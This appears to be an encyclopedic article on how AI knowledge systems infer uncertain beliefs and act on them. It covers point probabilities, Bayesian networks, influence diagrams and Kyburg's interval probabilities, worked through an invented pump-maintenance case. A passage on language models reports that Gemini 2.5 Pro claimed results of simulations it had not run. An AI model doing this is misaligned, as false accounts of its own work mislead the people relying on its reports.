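# Artificial Knowledge Systems That Infer Uncertain Beliefs from Evidence and Use Them to Make Decisions

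## What a system must do to get from evidence to a decision

An artificial knowledge system is a computer program that stores information about some part of the world, draws conclusions from it, and acts on them or advises a person who will. Early examples helped doctors identify infections and geologists look for ore. The conclusions are rarely certain, because laboratory tests give false positives, instruments drift, and patterns that hold for most patients don't hold for all. Since about 1960, researchers in artificial intelligence, statistics and philosophy have worked on how a program should represent uncertain conclusions and act on them.

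A system takes in evidence, such as a reading or a record of past cases, and infers conclusions that the evidence supports but does not guarantee. It then chooses an action. The right choice depends on how probable the conclusions are and on what is at stake.

In *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions*, a paper from the mid-1990s, the philosopher Henry Kyburg illustrates these steps with two people deciding whether to hold a picnic tomorrow. They have a barometer and a theory that gives the probability of rain for any air pressure. The theory requires the actual pressure, so they must first infer it from the barometer reading. Barometers can be wrong, and an error in the inferred pressure carries through to the decision. They then use the inferred pressure to work out the probability of rain, and use that probability to weigh a wet picnic against a cancelled one.

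Kyburg thought that the final step, making a decision, should govern the design of the earlier ones. In *Knowledge and Uncertainty* (1986), he wrote that many thinkers would say the main purpose of seeking knowledge is to make better decisions. Whether or not this is true of human enquiry, it seemed to him the right attitude to take toward artificial systems. He therefore asked for a single structure that would allow for both "uncertain inference from evidence and uncertain knowledge as a basis for decision". Most systems of his day had a method for inferring beliefs from evidence but offered little help in using them to make decisions.

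### Expert systems and the quarrel over probability

The question became practical with expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s designed to match a human specialist in a narrow field. The programs that came just before them had used probability theory, some of them well. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) describes a program by de Dombal and his colleagues for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. On average, over 90 per cent of its diagnoses were correct, compared with 65 to 80 per cent for expert physicians.

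But enthusiasm faded in the early 1970s. Clumsy user interfaces may have been part of the reason, but critics more often objected to the number of probabilities required. If a patient may have any combination of *n* diseases and show any combination of *m* findings, a complete probabilistic description takes $2^{n+m} - 1$ numbers. For ten diseases and ten findings, that is over a million. The early programs assumed that each patient has exactly one disease and that the findings are independent of one another once the disease is known. These assumptions cut the million to 109, but many people thought they described medicine poorly and did not match the way doctors reason.

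So builders turned to if-then rules, each with a number for its strength, as in MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections. Wise and Henrion (1985), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, reported that developers seemed to choose among such methods mainly for practical reasons, above all computing effort. Many people believed the choice made little difference to the results, but Wise and Henrion could find no experiment that had tested this. They also noticed a gap at the third step. Expert systems are presumably meant to lead to better decisions, yet the alternatives to probability came with no agreed procedure for making decisions.

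Wise and Henrion presented that paper at the first Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence workshop. The workshop met in Los Angeles from 10 to 12 July 1985, according to Kanal and Lemmer's *Proceedings of the First Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (1985)*. Parsons (1994), in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, recalls that the workshop's founders felt their views on probability were not getting a fair hearing. The mainstream view was that probabilistic methods needed too much computation and data for realistic problems. The early meetings were heated because some attendees believed there was more to uncertainty than probability.

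Researchers had already proposed the main ways to represent uncertain belief. Cheeseman (1985) argued in *In Defense of Probability* that a point probability, a single number between 0 and 1 for each statement, was enough and that the rival schemes were unnecessary. The workshop's programme, as reproduced in the ML Anthology, an online index of research papers, lists a paper by Cheeseman and one by Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, with "A Negative View" in its title. Glenn Shafer, also on the programme, had developed belief functions, which can assign support to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. The philosopher Isaac Levi represented one state of belief by a whole set of probability functions. Other researchers wanted default rules, which license a conclusion until an exception turns up and may use no numbers at all. A year after the first workshop, Kyburg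 proposed combining interval probabilities (a lower and an upper number for each statement) with two linked bodies of statements, one holding the evidence and the other the conclusions probable enough to act on.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

These people disagreed partly over a distinction that Kyburg drew at the start of *Representing Knowledge and Evidence for Decision* (1986). When someone rolls a die, nobody knows which face will come up. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of one sixth, and a gambler who knows this can calculate sensible bets. But the gambler may also be uncertain whether the die is fair. Kyburg observed that people routinely allow for uncertainty about the roll, but less often for uncertainty about whether the die is fair.

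A laboratory has rolled one die a hundred thousand times, and each face came up about equally often. A second die was found in a drawer. A sensible person might put the probability of a six on the next roll at one sixth for both. Twenty sixes in fifty further rolls should barely change that estimate for the laboratory's die, but should raise it a good deal for the one from the drawer. More rolls would also help settle whether the second die is fair, but they would not reduce the uncertainty about the next roll of a die known to be fair.

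Kyburg distinguished "knowledge of uncertainty" (that a die's faces are equally likely) from "uncertain knowledge" (the fallible belief that they are), and he wanted a system to keep track of both. A defender of point probabilities can reply that a system may spread its belief over all the ways the die might be biased and average over them. Much of the disagreement over the methods is about whether that average loses information a decision maker needs.

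### Probability, evidence and value

A *probability* is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It has two common interpretations. Under the frequency interpretation, it is a property of a population of similar events, such as the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses. Under the subjective interpretation, it is a person's degree of belief, given what that person knows. Henrion and colleagues point out that the two tend to converge where there are many observations and differ for events that belong to no obvious repeatable series. Their example was the discovery of room-temperature superconductivity before the year 2000, to which a subjectivist would assign a probability and a frequentist would not.

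*Conditioning* is the standard way to revise a probability when evidence comes in. If *H* is the statement in question and *E* the evidence, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

$$P(H \mid E) = P(H) \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

where $P(E \mid H)$ is how probable the evidence would be if *H* were true. Kyburg worked through a medical case. In a certain pool of patients 60 per cent carry a virus, and a test comes out positive for 90 per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 such patients, 600 are carriers and 540 of them test positive; of the 400 others, 80 do. A positive result therefore puts a patient among 620 people, of whom 540 carry the virus, and the probability that this patient does rises from 0.60 to 0.87. Kyburg stressed that nothing in the calculation is a gamble. Anyone who grants the percentages and the test result must grant the 0.87, by plain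 deduction.

A system must also keep apart two kinds of information in that example. The percentages are *general knowledge* about patients of a certain kind, and the positive result is *evidence about one case*. Dubois and Prade (1994) explain in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning* that new evidence about a case leaves the general knowledge unchanged but changes the case's *reference class*, the group to which it belongs. Learning that the test gave false positives twice as often as everyone had thought would instead revise the general knowledge and change the figures for every patient in the pool.

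Picking the reference class takes care even in artificial examples. In Kyburg's *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (1988), half the balls in a room are black, and ball 18 is in the room. On that evidence, the probability that ball 18 is black is 0.5. If we then learn that it is in an urn in which 80 per cent of the balls are black, the probability becomes 0.8, because the balls in the urn are a narrower group within the room. Real cases are often harder, because a patient or a machine belongs to many groups at once, and two relevant groups may overlap without either containing the other.

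General knowledge usually comes from a sample, and statisticians usually report how precisely the sample determines the true value by giving a *confidence interval*. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. Each possible true rate of heads has a range of counts that would occur at least 95 per cent of the time, leaving out the extremes at both ends. For a rate of 0.5 the range is 40 to 60, which just includes the observed 60. For 0.4 it stops at 50, and for 0.7 it starts at 61, so both of those rates are excluded. The remaining rates, from just under 0.50 to just under 0.70, make up the 95 per cent confidence interval. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the interval would shrink to about 0.57 to 0.63.

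The 95 per cent describes the procedure, which would capture the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time if repeated over and over. It does not follow that *this* interval, from just under 0.50 to just under 0.70, has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true rate, and Morey and colleagues (2016) devote much of *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* to people who suppose that it does. Yet a system that must act has only this one interval to use. Kyburg saw a similar difficulty with hypothesis tests. In *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, a paper of the late 1980s, he agreed with the statistician Allan Birnbaum that people can learn not to state the forbidden interpretation, though it is hard to know what else to think.

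The third step needs a *utility* for each outcome, which is a number for how much the decision maker values it. Money can often be used as the measure, but a loss that would bankrupt a small firm is worse for that firm than the amount of money lost suggests. An action's *expected utility* is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability, and the classical advice is to take the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a dry picnic has a utility of 10, a wet one −5, and calling it off 2 whatever the weather. If the probability of rain is 0.3, holding the picnic has an expected utility of $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-5) = 5.5$, which is more than 2, so it should go ahead. If the probability of rain is 0.6, the expected utility of holding it falls to 1, so it should be called off.

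When every outcome is undesirable, it is simpler to use *loss*, which is utility with the sign reversed, and choose the action with the smallest expected loss. A *decision rule* is any procedure, including this one, that uses probabilities and values to choose an action.

The decision step also constrains the numbers it uses, an argument Kyburg used early in his 1986 paper. Calling off the picnic is worth 2 whether or not it rains, so its expected utility should be 2. If a system gives rain the number *p* and no rain the number *q*, the calculation returns $2p + 2q$, which equals 2 only when $p + q = 1$. A system whose numbers for a statement and its denial don't sum to 1 will therefore compute the wrong expected utility even when the value is certain. MYCIN's numbers were not designed for this calculation. Kyburg accepted the argument for any system that uses single numbers, then gave reasons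 for not using them.

### The pump

All these methods can be tried on one invented maintenance decision. A pump in a plant has started to show a warning sign. Of the 50 comparable pumps in the plant's records that showed the same sign, 10 failed within a month. A failure would cost 100 units of currency, and servicing the pump now would certainly prevent it. The service costs 15 units in one version of the case and 25 in the other. The engineer in charge can service the pump or leave it running, and wants only to minimize the expected cost.

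This example is deliberately simple. Nothing known about this pump distinguishes it from the 50, so the choice of reference class is not yet in dispute, and loss can be measured in money. Both of Kyburg's uncertainties are still present. Even if engineers knew that exactly one in five such pumps fails, they could not tell whether this one would. They also do not know the rate for certain, because 50 pumps are a small sample and the true rate may be noticeably higher or lower than the 10 failures suggest.

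The designer of a system that makes this decision must choose whether its numbers come from frequencies alone or also from expert judgement, and how many numbers to assign to each statement. The system needs a way to combine evidence when a second sign appears that the records cover less well. The designer must also decide whether the system may accept a conclusion such as "the failure rate is below 30 per cent" and reason from it as a fact, or must include the uncertainty in every later calculation. The system also needs a decision rule that still gives an answer when servicing looks cheaper than not servicing at one end of the plausible range of failure rates and more expensive at the other.

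## One probability for each statement

The simplest design gives every statement a point probability, revises it by conditioning on evidence, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Its defenders in the 1980s thought that most objections came from treating probabilities as frequencies. Cheeseman pointed out that if a probability is just the share of past trials that succeeded, one success in one trial makes the next success certain, and the probability is undefined before any trials. He instead adopted a subjective interpretation in which a statement has a probability only relative to some body of evidence, so two people with different evidence may assign it different probabilities without either being mistaken.

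The physicist E. T. Jaynes took the same view, writing in *Probability Theory as Logic* that probabilities "express fundamentally logical inferences pertaining to individual cases". In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), the statistician Dennis Lindley challenged the inventors of other methods to name anything their methods could do that probability could not do better, and worked through examples from fuzzy logic and belief functions.

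The interpretation of probability often makes no difference. In an urn problem that Kyburg used in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning* (1993), someone draws a black ball, and the probability that it came from the first urn is 3/7 whether one thinks in terms of frequencies, logic or personal belief. Difficulties arise when the problem doesn't give the starting probabilities, because Bayes' rule needs a *prior*, a probability held before the evidence comes in, and someone has to supply it.

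Cheeseman proposed spreading belief evenly over the possibilities unless some information favours some of them. If a die is known to be loaded, but nobody knows toward which face, a six gets the same probability of 1/6 as on a fair die. Critics said that this number implied more knowledge than anyone had. Cheeseman replied that the probability describes a state of knowledge, not the die, so it can reasonably change after a few hundred throws.

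### The pump with a flat prior

Applied to the pump, this advice produces a *flat prior*, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *f* failures among *n* pumps, Bayes' rule then gives the next pump a failure probability of

$$\frac{f+1}{n+2}$$

The estimate is the same as if the engineer had seen two extra pumps, one that failed and one that did not. With 10 failures among 50 pumps, the estimated probability of failure is 11/52, or about 0.21. Leaving the pump running therefore has an expected cost of about 21 units. The engineer should service it if the service costs 15 units, but not if it costs 25.

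The failure rate remains uncertain. Its updated distribution has a standard deviation of almost 0.06, and there is roughly one chance in four that the true rate exceeds 0.25, in which case servicing the pump at a cost of 25 would have been the better choice. Cheeseman argued that in such cases the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. The expected cost of leaving the pump is 100 times the failure rate, so the whole distribution leads to the same action as its average.

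The spread around a probability matters if the engineer could gather more evidence before deciding. Cheeseman imagined a black box that prints decimal digits. Before it has printed anything, the probability that the next digit is 7 is 0.1. After 10,000 digits in which each numeral has appeared 1,000 times, the probability is still 0.1, but the standard deviation around it has shrunk to about 0.003, and another hundred digits would hardly change the estimate. A Bayesian program can keep the whole distribution to judge whether more data are worth collecting, and reduce it to one number only when it has to act.

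### Why a single number has to be a probability

Several arguments are meant to show that a system with one number per statement must follow the probability axioms. Kyburg argues from expected utility that, because an action can be worth the same whether or not *E* holds, the numbers *p* for *E* and *q* for not-*E* must satisfy $p + q = 1$. This argument extends easily to incompatible events. Suppose an action is worth *U* if either of two incompatible events, A and B, occurs, and nothing otherwise. A system can compute the action's expected utility from the events separately or from their combination, and the answers agree only if the number for "A or B" is the sum of the numbers for A and B.

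The *Dutch book* argument uses bets to show that an agent whose probabilities violate the axioms can be made to lose money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an example with two outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. An agent gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and regards each probability as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the outcome occurs. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for 1.10. One ticket pays out, so the agent gets back 1 and loses 0.10 whichever outcome occurs. If the probabilities had summed to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from the agent instead. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved the converse in 1955, showing that no such bets can guarantee a loss for an agent whose probabilities obey the axioms.

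One objection is that nobody has to bet. A defender can reply that the bets only illustrate an inconsistency, since the agent values the same pair of tickets at both 1.10 and 1. A more serious objection is that an agent may not have one fair price for each ticket. Someone who would pay at most 0.4 for either ticket, and would sell either for no less than 0.6, cannot be led into a sure loss this way and has no single number to use in the argument.

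The physicist Richard Cox did without bets or utilities. Cheeseman lists the requirements, which look modest:

- A real number represents how plausible a statement is, and the ends of the scale agree with ordinary logic.
- If a statement becomes slightly more plausible, its denial becomes slightly less so.
- The order of evaluation makes no difference, and equivalent problems get the same answer.
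- The reasoner uses all the available evidence where possible.

Cox concluded that any such measure is probability, perhaps on a relabelled scale. The main step concerns conjunctions. The plausibility of "A and B" should be some function *F* of the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B once A is granted. Since "(A and B) and C" is the same statement as "A and (B and C)", *F* must satisfy

$$F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)$$

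and the well-behaved solutions amount to multiplication after a change of scale.

In 1986 Eric Horvitz, David Heckerman and Curtis Langlotz compared the rival methods by which requirements of this sort each one did not meet. In 1999, however, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that the theorem fails when there are only finitely many possibilities. A finite set of statements has finitely many plausibilities, so the equation has to hold only at those values, and Halpern constructed a function that satisfies it there but cannot be rescaled into multiplication. The proof can be repaired by assuming that the reasoner can consider enough further statements to fill in the scale, such as the results of more and more coin tosses. That is a reasonable assumption about an idealised reasoner, but it is much less obvious than the requirements on Cheeseman's list.

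All these arguments assume that each statement gets a single number. They count against a program that attaches single numbers to its conclusions but combines them by rules other than those of probability, as many expert systems did. They give no reason to prefer one number to two, though Cheeseman argues that the second number makes no difference to what one does.

### How a Bayesian network stores knowledge

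*Bayesian networks*, also known as belief networks or knowledge maps, answered the remaining complaint that probability needs too many numbers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did the most to develop them, in the 1980s. A network has a node for each variable and arrows between variables that directly influence one another. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its *parents*, the nodes with arrows pointing to it.

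Suppose the engineer's warning sign often comes from a worn bearing, which tends to make a grinding noise. A network for pumps that show the sign has three nodes, "worn", "noise" and "failure", with arrows from "worn" to the other two. The figures here are invented so that the probability of failure, before anyone has listened to the pump, is again 0.21.

| Node | If the bearing is worn | If the bearing is sound |
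|---|---|---|
| Bearing worn (0.25 overall) | – | – |
| Grinding noise | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Failure within a month | 0.72 | 0.04 |

There is no arrow between "noise" and "failure". This states that, once one knows the condition of the bearing, the noise says nothing more about whether the pump will fail. The probability of any complete description of the pump is then a product of entries from the tables:

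$$P(W, N, F) = P(W)\,P(N \mid W)\,P(F \mid W)$$

The engineer listens and hears grinding. A quarter of the pumps have worn bearings and 80 per cent of those grind, so 20 per cent of all pumps have worn bearings and grind. Another 7.5 per cent have sound bearings and grind. The probability that this bearing is worn is therefore 20/27.5, or 0.73. The program carries this figure along the other arrow, and the probability of failure becomes $0.73 \times 0.72 + 0.27 \times 0.04$, about 0.53. If the pump had been quiet, the probability of wear would have dropped to 0.07 and the probability of failure to 0.09.

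The network needed five numbers where a full table would need seven, but the saving grows quickly with size. The Asia network for lung disease, a teaching example, has eight yes-or-no variables and needs 18 numbers where a full table would need 255. Larger networks also need faster ways to update their probabilities. Pearl devised a method in which each node passes messages to its neighbours, which gives exact results when the arrows form no loops. In networks with many loops, exact calculation can take impractically long, so programs approximate instead.

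The approach depends on experts being able to say which variables are independent. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, argued that people find this easier than putting probabilities on events. He was building Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, with more than 60 diseases and over 100 findings. He and his expert first tried to draw the whole network at once and failed. They succeeded in about 40 hours by comparing diseases two at a time and drawing small networks for each comparison. By grouping diseases that a finding did not help to tell apart, they also cut the probabilities the expert had to supply from 75,000 to 14,000. Edward Shortliffe, one of the creators of MYCIN, wrote in his foreword that the work had convinced him that formal probabilistic methods were practical in expert systems. (A controlled test of Pathfinder comes later,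 with the other comparisons of methods.)

### Adding actions and utilities

An *influence diagram* is a Bayesian network with two more kinds of node. A decision node lists the available actions, and a utility node gives the value of each combination of action and outcome. An arrow into the decision node from "noise" means that the engineer will know whether the pump is grinding before choosing. To solve the diagram, a program computes the expected cost of every action for each thing the engineer might learn, and records the action with the lowest.

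If servicing costs 25 and the pump grinds, leaving it running has an expected cost of about 53, so the engineer should service it. If it is quiet, leaving it has an expected cost of about 9, so the engineer should not. The chance of grinding is 0.275, and the average cost of this policy is

$$0.275 \times 25 + 0.725 \times 8.7 \approx 13.2$$

Without listening, the engineer's best option is to leave the pump running, at an expected cost of 21. Listening is therefore worth up to about 7.8 units, and the engineer can calculate this from the diagram before collecting any evidence. The strongest practical argument for the Bayesian design is that the same numbers can be used to make inferences, choose an action, and decide whether to find out more.

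### Evidence that is itself uncertain

The calculation assumed that the engineer knows whether the pump grinds. Suppose instead that there is only a poor recording, and a technician who has listened to it says the odds that the pump grinds are "fifty-fifty". The system cannot condition on grinding or on quiet, because it has not learned which is true.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that the system should accept the new probability *q* for the noise and carry it through:

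$$P_{\text{new}}(F) = q\,P(F \mid N) + (1-q)\,P(F \mid \text{not } N)$$

If *q* is 0.5, the probability of failure is 0.31, halfway between 0.53 and 0.09. Servicing at 25 is then the better choice. The rule is sound as long as the recording has not changed how strongly noise indicates failure.

Pearl's method, *virtual evidence*, treats the recording as a new node with an arrow from "noise". The new node's table needs only the ratio of the recording's probability if the pump grinds to its probability if it doesn't. The system multiplies the odds of grinding by that ratio. If "fifty-fifty" means that the recording is equally probable whether or not the pump grinds, the ratio is 1. The recording then gives no information about the grinding, so the probability of failure stays at 0.21 and the engineer should leave the pump alone.

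So the same words from the technician lead to opposite actions, though neither method is wrong. Under Jeffrey's rule, *q* is a final opinion that already includes whatever the technician knew about pumps. The ratio describes only the recording, and the network supplies the background knowledge. A designer has to ask explicitly for one or the other. When there are several reports, their order matters under Jeffrey's rule, because a later opinion about the noise replaces an earlier one. Ratios can be multiplied in any order, provided the reports are independent given whether the pump grinds.

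Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each item of evidence shifts the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a fixed amount. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a paper from the mid-1980s that went online in 2013, Heckerman (2013) argued that a measure of changing belief must be based on this shift to meet a short list of natural requirements, such as giving the same result whatever the order of the evidence.

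### Purple balls

Kyburg thought that point probabilities implied knowledge that the people who held them did not have. In his example, a person is about to draw balls from some source and has no evidence about their colours. The person gives the first ball a probability of 0.01 of being purple, and would give the second a probability of 0.02 if the first turned out to be purple. The draws are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order does not affect the person's probabilities. Kyburg observed that this person must be 99 per cent sure that no more than 11 per cent of the balls will be purple in the infinitely long run.

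The derivation takes a few lines. Let *X* be the long-run share of purple balls, about which the person is uncertain. The average value of *X* must be 0.01, the probability for any single ball. The average value of $X^2$ must be the probability that two balls are both purple, which is $0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$. The variance of *X* is therefore

$$0.0002 - 0.01^2 = 0.0001$$

Under Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a quantity differs from its average by *k* or more is at most its variance divided by $k^2$. To reach 0.11, *X* must exceed its average by 0.10, which has a probability of at most $0.0001/0.01 = 0.01$. To reach one half, it must exceed its average by 0.49, which has a probability of at most $0.0001/0.2401$, or about 0.0004. So the person must be at least about 0.9996 sure that no more than half the balls are purple. Kyburg prints 0.99996, which seems to have one 9 too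 many. That figure does not follow from his assumptions, because a person could satisfy them while giving a probability of 0.0004 to a source in which slightly more than half the balls are purple.

Bayesians reply that 0.02 is already a strong opinion. Someone who knew almost nothing about the source would be very surprised to draw a purple ball first and would then expect many more. In the family of priors that includes the flat one, raising the probability only from 0.01 to 0.02 after that draw is equivalent to having already seen 98 balls, about one of them purple. Someone who raises it so little has plenty of evidence, or is acting as if they had, and should be confident about the long run. If the second figure is 0.5 instead, the prior is equivalent to having seen about one ball. The variance rises to 0.0049, and Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 51 per cent confidence that the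 share stays below 11 per cent.

This removes the 99 per cent confidence, but not all confidence. Markov's inequality, a cruder bound, uses only the average of *X*. If the average is 0.01, the probability that the share reaches 11 per cent is at most 0.01/0.11, so the person must still be at least about 91 per cent sure that it won't, whatever the second number is. This remaining confidence comes from the 0.01. A defender can say, with some justification, that 0.01 doesn't represent ignorance either. But then the person with no evidence needs to know which number does, and any answer will have consequences of this kind for the long run.

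### Whose probabilities?

Kyburg's broader objection was that Cheeseman's approach was subjective. Cheeseman had said that ideal observers with the same information should arrive at the same probability. Kyburg complained that Cheeseman gave no guidance on how to become an ideal observer. He wrote that "one man's subjective bias is another man's rational insight," since everyone presumably thinks the ideal observer agrees with them.

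Cheeseman had some guidance, but his own example shows its limits. If we know only that a ship is somewhere in the Atlantic, it seems right to give equal areas equal probabilities. If we also learn that it has sailed to an assigned latitude, but not which one, it seems right to give equal bands of latitude equal probabilities. The two assignments disagree about how likely the ship is to be near the equator, so spreading belief evenly requires some knowledge of what to spread it over. Cheeseman accepted this and wrote that complex cases need careful analysis one by one.

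The choice of prior hardly matters for the pump. The flat prior adds one failure and one survival to the records and gives a failure probability of 0.212, while another standard prior adds half of each and gives 0.206. But if the records held only three pumps, none of which had failed, the flat prior would give 0.20 and the other 0.125. With a service price of 15, the engineer would then service the pump only under the flat prior.

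Defenders answer with convergence theorems, of which Bruno de Finetti's is the most famous. If two people agree that a sequence of trials is exchangeable, and neither starts with probabilities of 0 or 1, then enough trials will bring their probabilities as close together as anyone requires. Suppose a second engineer's prior is equivalent to 50 earlier pumps with one failure. The plant's records raise this engineer's probability of failure to 11/100, so servicing does not seem worth 15. If the records showed 100 failures among 500 pumps, the first engineer's probability would be 0.20 and the second's 0.18, and they would agree on what to do at either price.

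Kyburg pointed out, however, that for any number of trials, some initial disagreement is large enough to survive them. A third engineer whose prior was equivalent to 10,000 pumps with 100 failures would still put the failure probability at 0.02 after those same 500. The axioms allow this. A Bayesian can fairly ask the third engineer for evidence of the 10,000 pumps, and in practice this settles many disagreements. But it is a request for frequencies, which Kyburg wanted in the system from the start. He was also not reassured by the argument that subjective probabilities vary little in practice, because small differences in some of them can produce large differences in others.

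### Language models as a source of the model

Those who assign one probability to each statement have always had to explain where the numbers come from. Experts are expensive, and data are often scarce. In the 2020s, researchers began trying to get the numbers, and sometimes the whole model, from large language models.

Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, took 80 published networks, from medicine to finance, removed the probabilities and asked language models to fill in the tables. Most of the models came closer to the published figures than a table of equal probabilities did. The researchers then used the model's answers as a prior and combined them with data:

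$$p_i = \frac{\alpha q_i + c_i}{\alpha + \sum_j c_j}$$

Here $q_i$ is the language model's probability for a value, $c_i$ is the number of cases with that value in the data, and α is the number of imaginary cases that the model's probabilities count as. The pump's 11/52 comes from the same formula, with $q = 1/2$ and α = 2. With GPT-4o's probabilities as the prior, 3 real cases gave better tables than 30 cases alone. With 10,000 cases, the raw frequencies gave better tables. Nafar and colleagues could not rule out that the published networks were in the language models' training data, which would make the results look better than they should.

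Language models can also draw the network's arrows. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) obtains a whole structure from a single query. In *ANCHOR*, by Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026), a language model lists the factors that bear on a question, groups them under hidden causes, and estimates how strongly each one counts. Ordinary probability calculations then combine the estimates. The researchers tested how well the system matched people's judgments of which of two circumstances better supported an outcome. It scored 0.61, compared with 0.47 when the same language model stated its probabilities directly and 0.33 for guessing. Qiu and colleagues warn that a model's biases and invented structures pass into the network, and recommend that people check it.

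A more flexible approach replaces the network with a *probabilistic program*, code that describes how the observations could have come about, including the random steps. Separate software then conditions the program on the actual observations. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, had a language model write a new program for each of a series of stories about sports matches. The programs' conclusions were closer to people's judgements than the language model's direct answers were. This is evidence that the programs resemble human reasoning, but only indirect evidence that they are accurate. *AutoStan* (2026) measures how well a model predicts data it has not used, which is nearer to what a decision maker wants. A coding agent edits a statistical model, fits it, and keeps or reverts the change based on that measure.

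The language model may be able to do the updating itself, without a separate model, but Filbry and colleagues found that this depends on the conditions. When they asked about related events in separate conversations, the answers broke the probability axioms in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and axiom they tested. When they asked within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke the axioms in 10 per cent of scenarios. They also had models identify invented proteins from a series of experiments, with all the relevant probabilities supplied. Models updated badly if they answered without reasoning, but those that reasoned came close to the exact answer when it had a formula. When it had none, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had not run. Given a tool for running code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian reasoner. These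 models are well behind the best of late 2026, so their failures are probably less informative than their successes.

A small experiment in *Bellman Language Models* (2026) examined the last step, from probabilities to action. In a simulated coding task, a language model estimated the probabilities of each move's outcomes, and a standard algorithm computed the best policy from them. This policy took 29.94 minutes per task, the same as one computed from the true probabilities. When a language model chose the moves directly, the task took 32.96 minutes with quick judgements and 32.21 with reasoning, though the reasoned choices came from an older model. Claude models made both the estimates and the choices, and Claude had also written the simulated world, its probabilities, and a list of states designed to be sufficient. The algorithm therefore started from a well-posed problem, which the engineer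 with the pump may not have.

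## Kyburg's two-level system of interval probabilities

Kyburg accepted less precise probabilities as the price of basing them all on known frequencies. In his theory, which philosophers now call *evidential probability*, a probability relates a statement *S* to a body of knowledge *K*, and its value is an interval:

$$\mathrm{Prob}(S, K) = [p, q]$$

Kyburg regarded this as an objective, logical relation. Anyone who knows exactly *K* ought to give *S* this interval, so two people with the same knowledge should give the same interval, and neither has to choose a prior. Kyburg used tickets to explain what the interval means in practice. Suppose a ticket pays 1 unit if the pump fails, and the probability of failure is [0.10, 0.34]. It is then irrational to buy the ticket for more than 0.34 or to sell it for less than 0.10. The theory allows any price in between.

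The numbers come from *direct inference*, which uses the proportions in a group to assign probabilities to its members. If we know only that ball A is in a box where 95 of the 100 balls are red, the probability that A is red is [0.95, 0.95]. We rarely know a proportion exactly. *In Defence of Intervals* (Kyburg, 1988) represents the world as an urn of balls and our knowledge as the set of urns it could be. If we know that between 20 and 30 per cent of the balls are black, the set contains every urn with a proportion in that range. The probability that a particular ball is black is then [0.2, 0.3], provided we know nothing else about it.

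Many statements are not about members of a group with known proportions. Kyburg dealt with them by requiring that two statements have the same probability if we know that they are either both true or both false. "I will win my bet" then has the same probability as "the Mets will win their next game", for which there are plenty of records. If no records help, we know only that between 0 and 100 per cent of the relevant cases have the property, so the probability is [0, 1]. *Confirmation, Decision, and Evidential Probability* (Peden, 2017), a thesis that sets out and extends Kyburg's theory, gives the example of whether Borneo will have more rain than the Amazon in the year 250,000.

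These intervals don't add as point probabilities do. If *S* has the interval [*p*, *q*], its denial has [1 − *q*, 1 − *p*]. For two statements that cannot both be true, however, adding the lower ends and the upper ends can give too wide an interval. Suppose we know that a die favours either the one or the two, and that one face gains whatever probability the other loses. Each of these faces might have the interval [0.10, 0.23]. Adding the ends would give "one or two" the interval [0.20, 0.46], but its probability stays close to 1/3. A program therefore has to store the possible distributions, not just an interval for each face.

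In *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference*, a paper from the early 1990s, Kyburg (2013) counted possible worlds to justify using the proportion in a group as the probability for a member. If the proportion of Bs that are A is between *p* and *q*, and all we know about *a* is that it is a B, then *a* could be any of them. So *a* is an A in a proportion between *p* and *q* of the worlds that fit our evidence. This treats every B as equally eligible to be *a*, which looks rather like the even spreading of belief that Kyburg disliked in Cheeseman. Kyburg replied that if some objects come up more often than others, one should count the occasions of choosing instead of the objects. For example, an engineer who mostly inspects old pumps should count inspections, not pumps. Someone must still decide what to count, but that decision is at least about records.

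### Choosing the reference class

For a case that belongs to several groups, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach had advised using the narrowest group with adequate statistics. Kyburg worked this advice into a set of rules based on whether two intervals *conflict*, meaning that neither lies inside the other. For example, [0.3, 0.5] conflicts with [0.4, 0.8] but not with [0, 1]. Kyburg, in *Evidential and Practical Certainty*, a paper from around 1990, names four principles:

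1. *Subset.* If two classes conflict and one contains the other, use the narrower. In an example of Peden's, lions attack their handlers in under 1 per cent of encounters, and very hungry lions do so in over 75 per cent. Someone handling a very hungry lion should use the second figure.
2. *Supersample.* If one sample is part of another, use the larger one. If the first 20 of the 50 pump records happened to include 7 of the 10 failures, the engineer would still have to use all 50.
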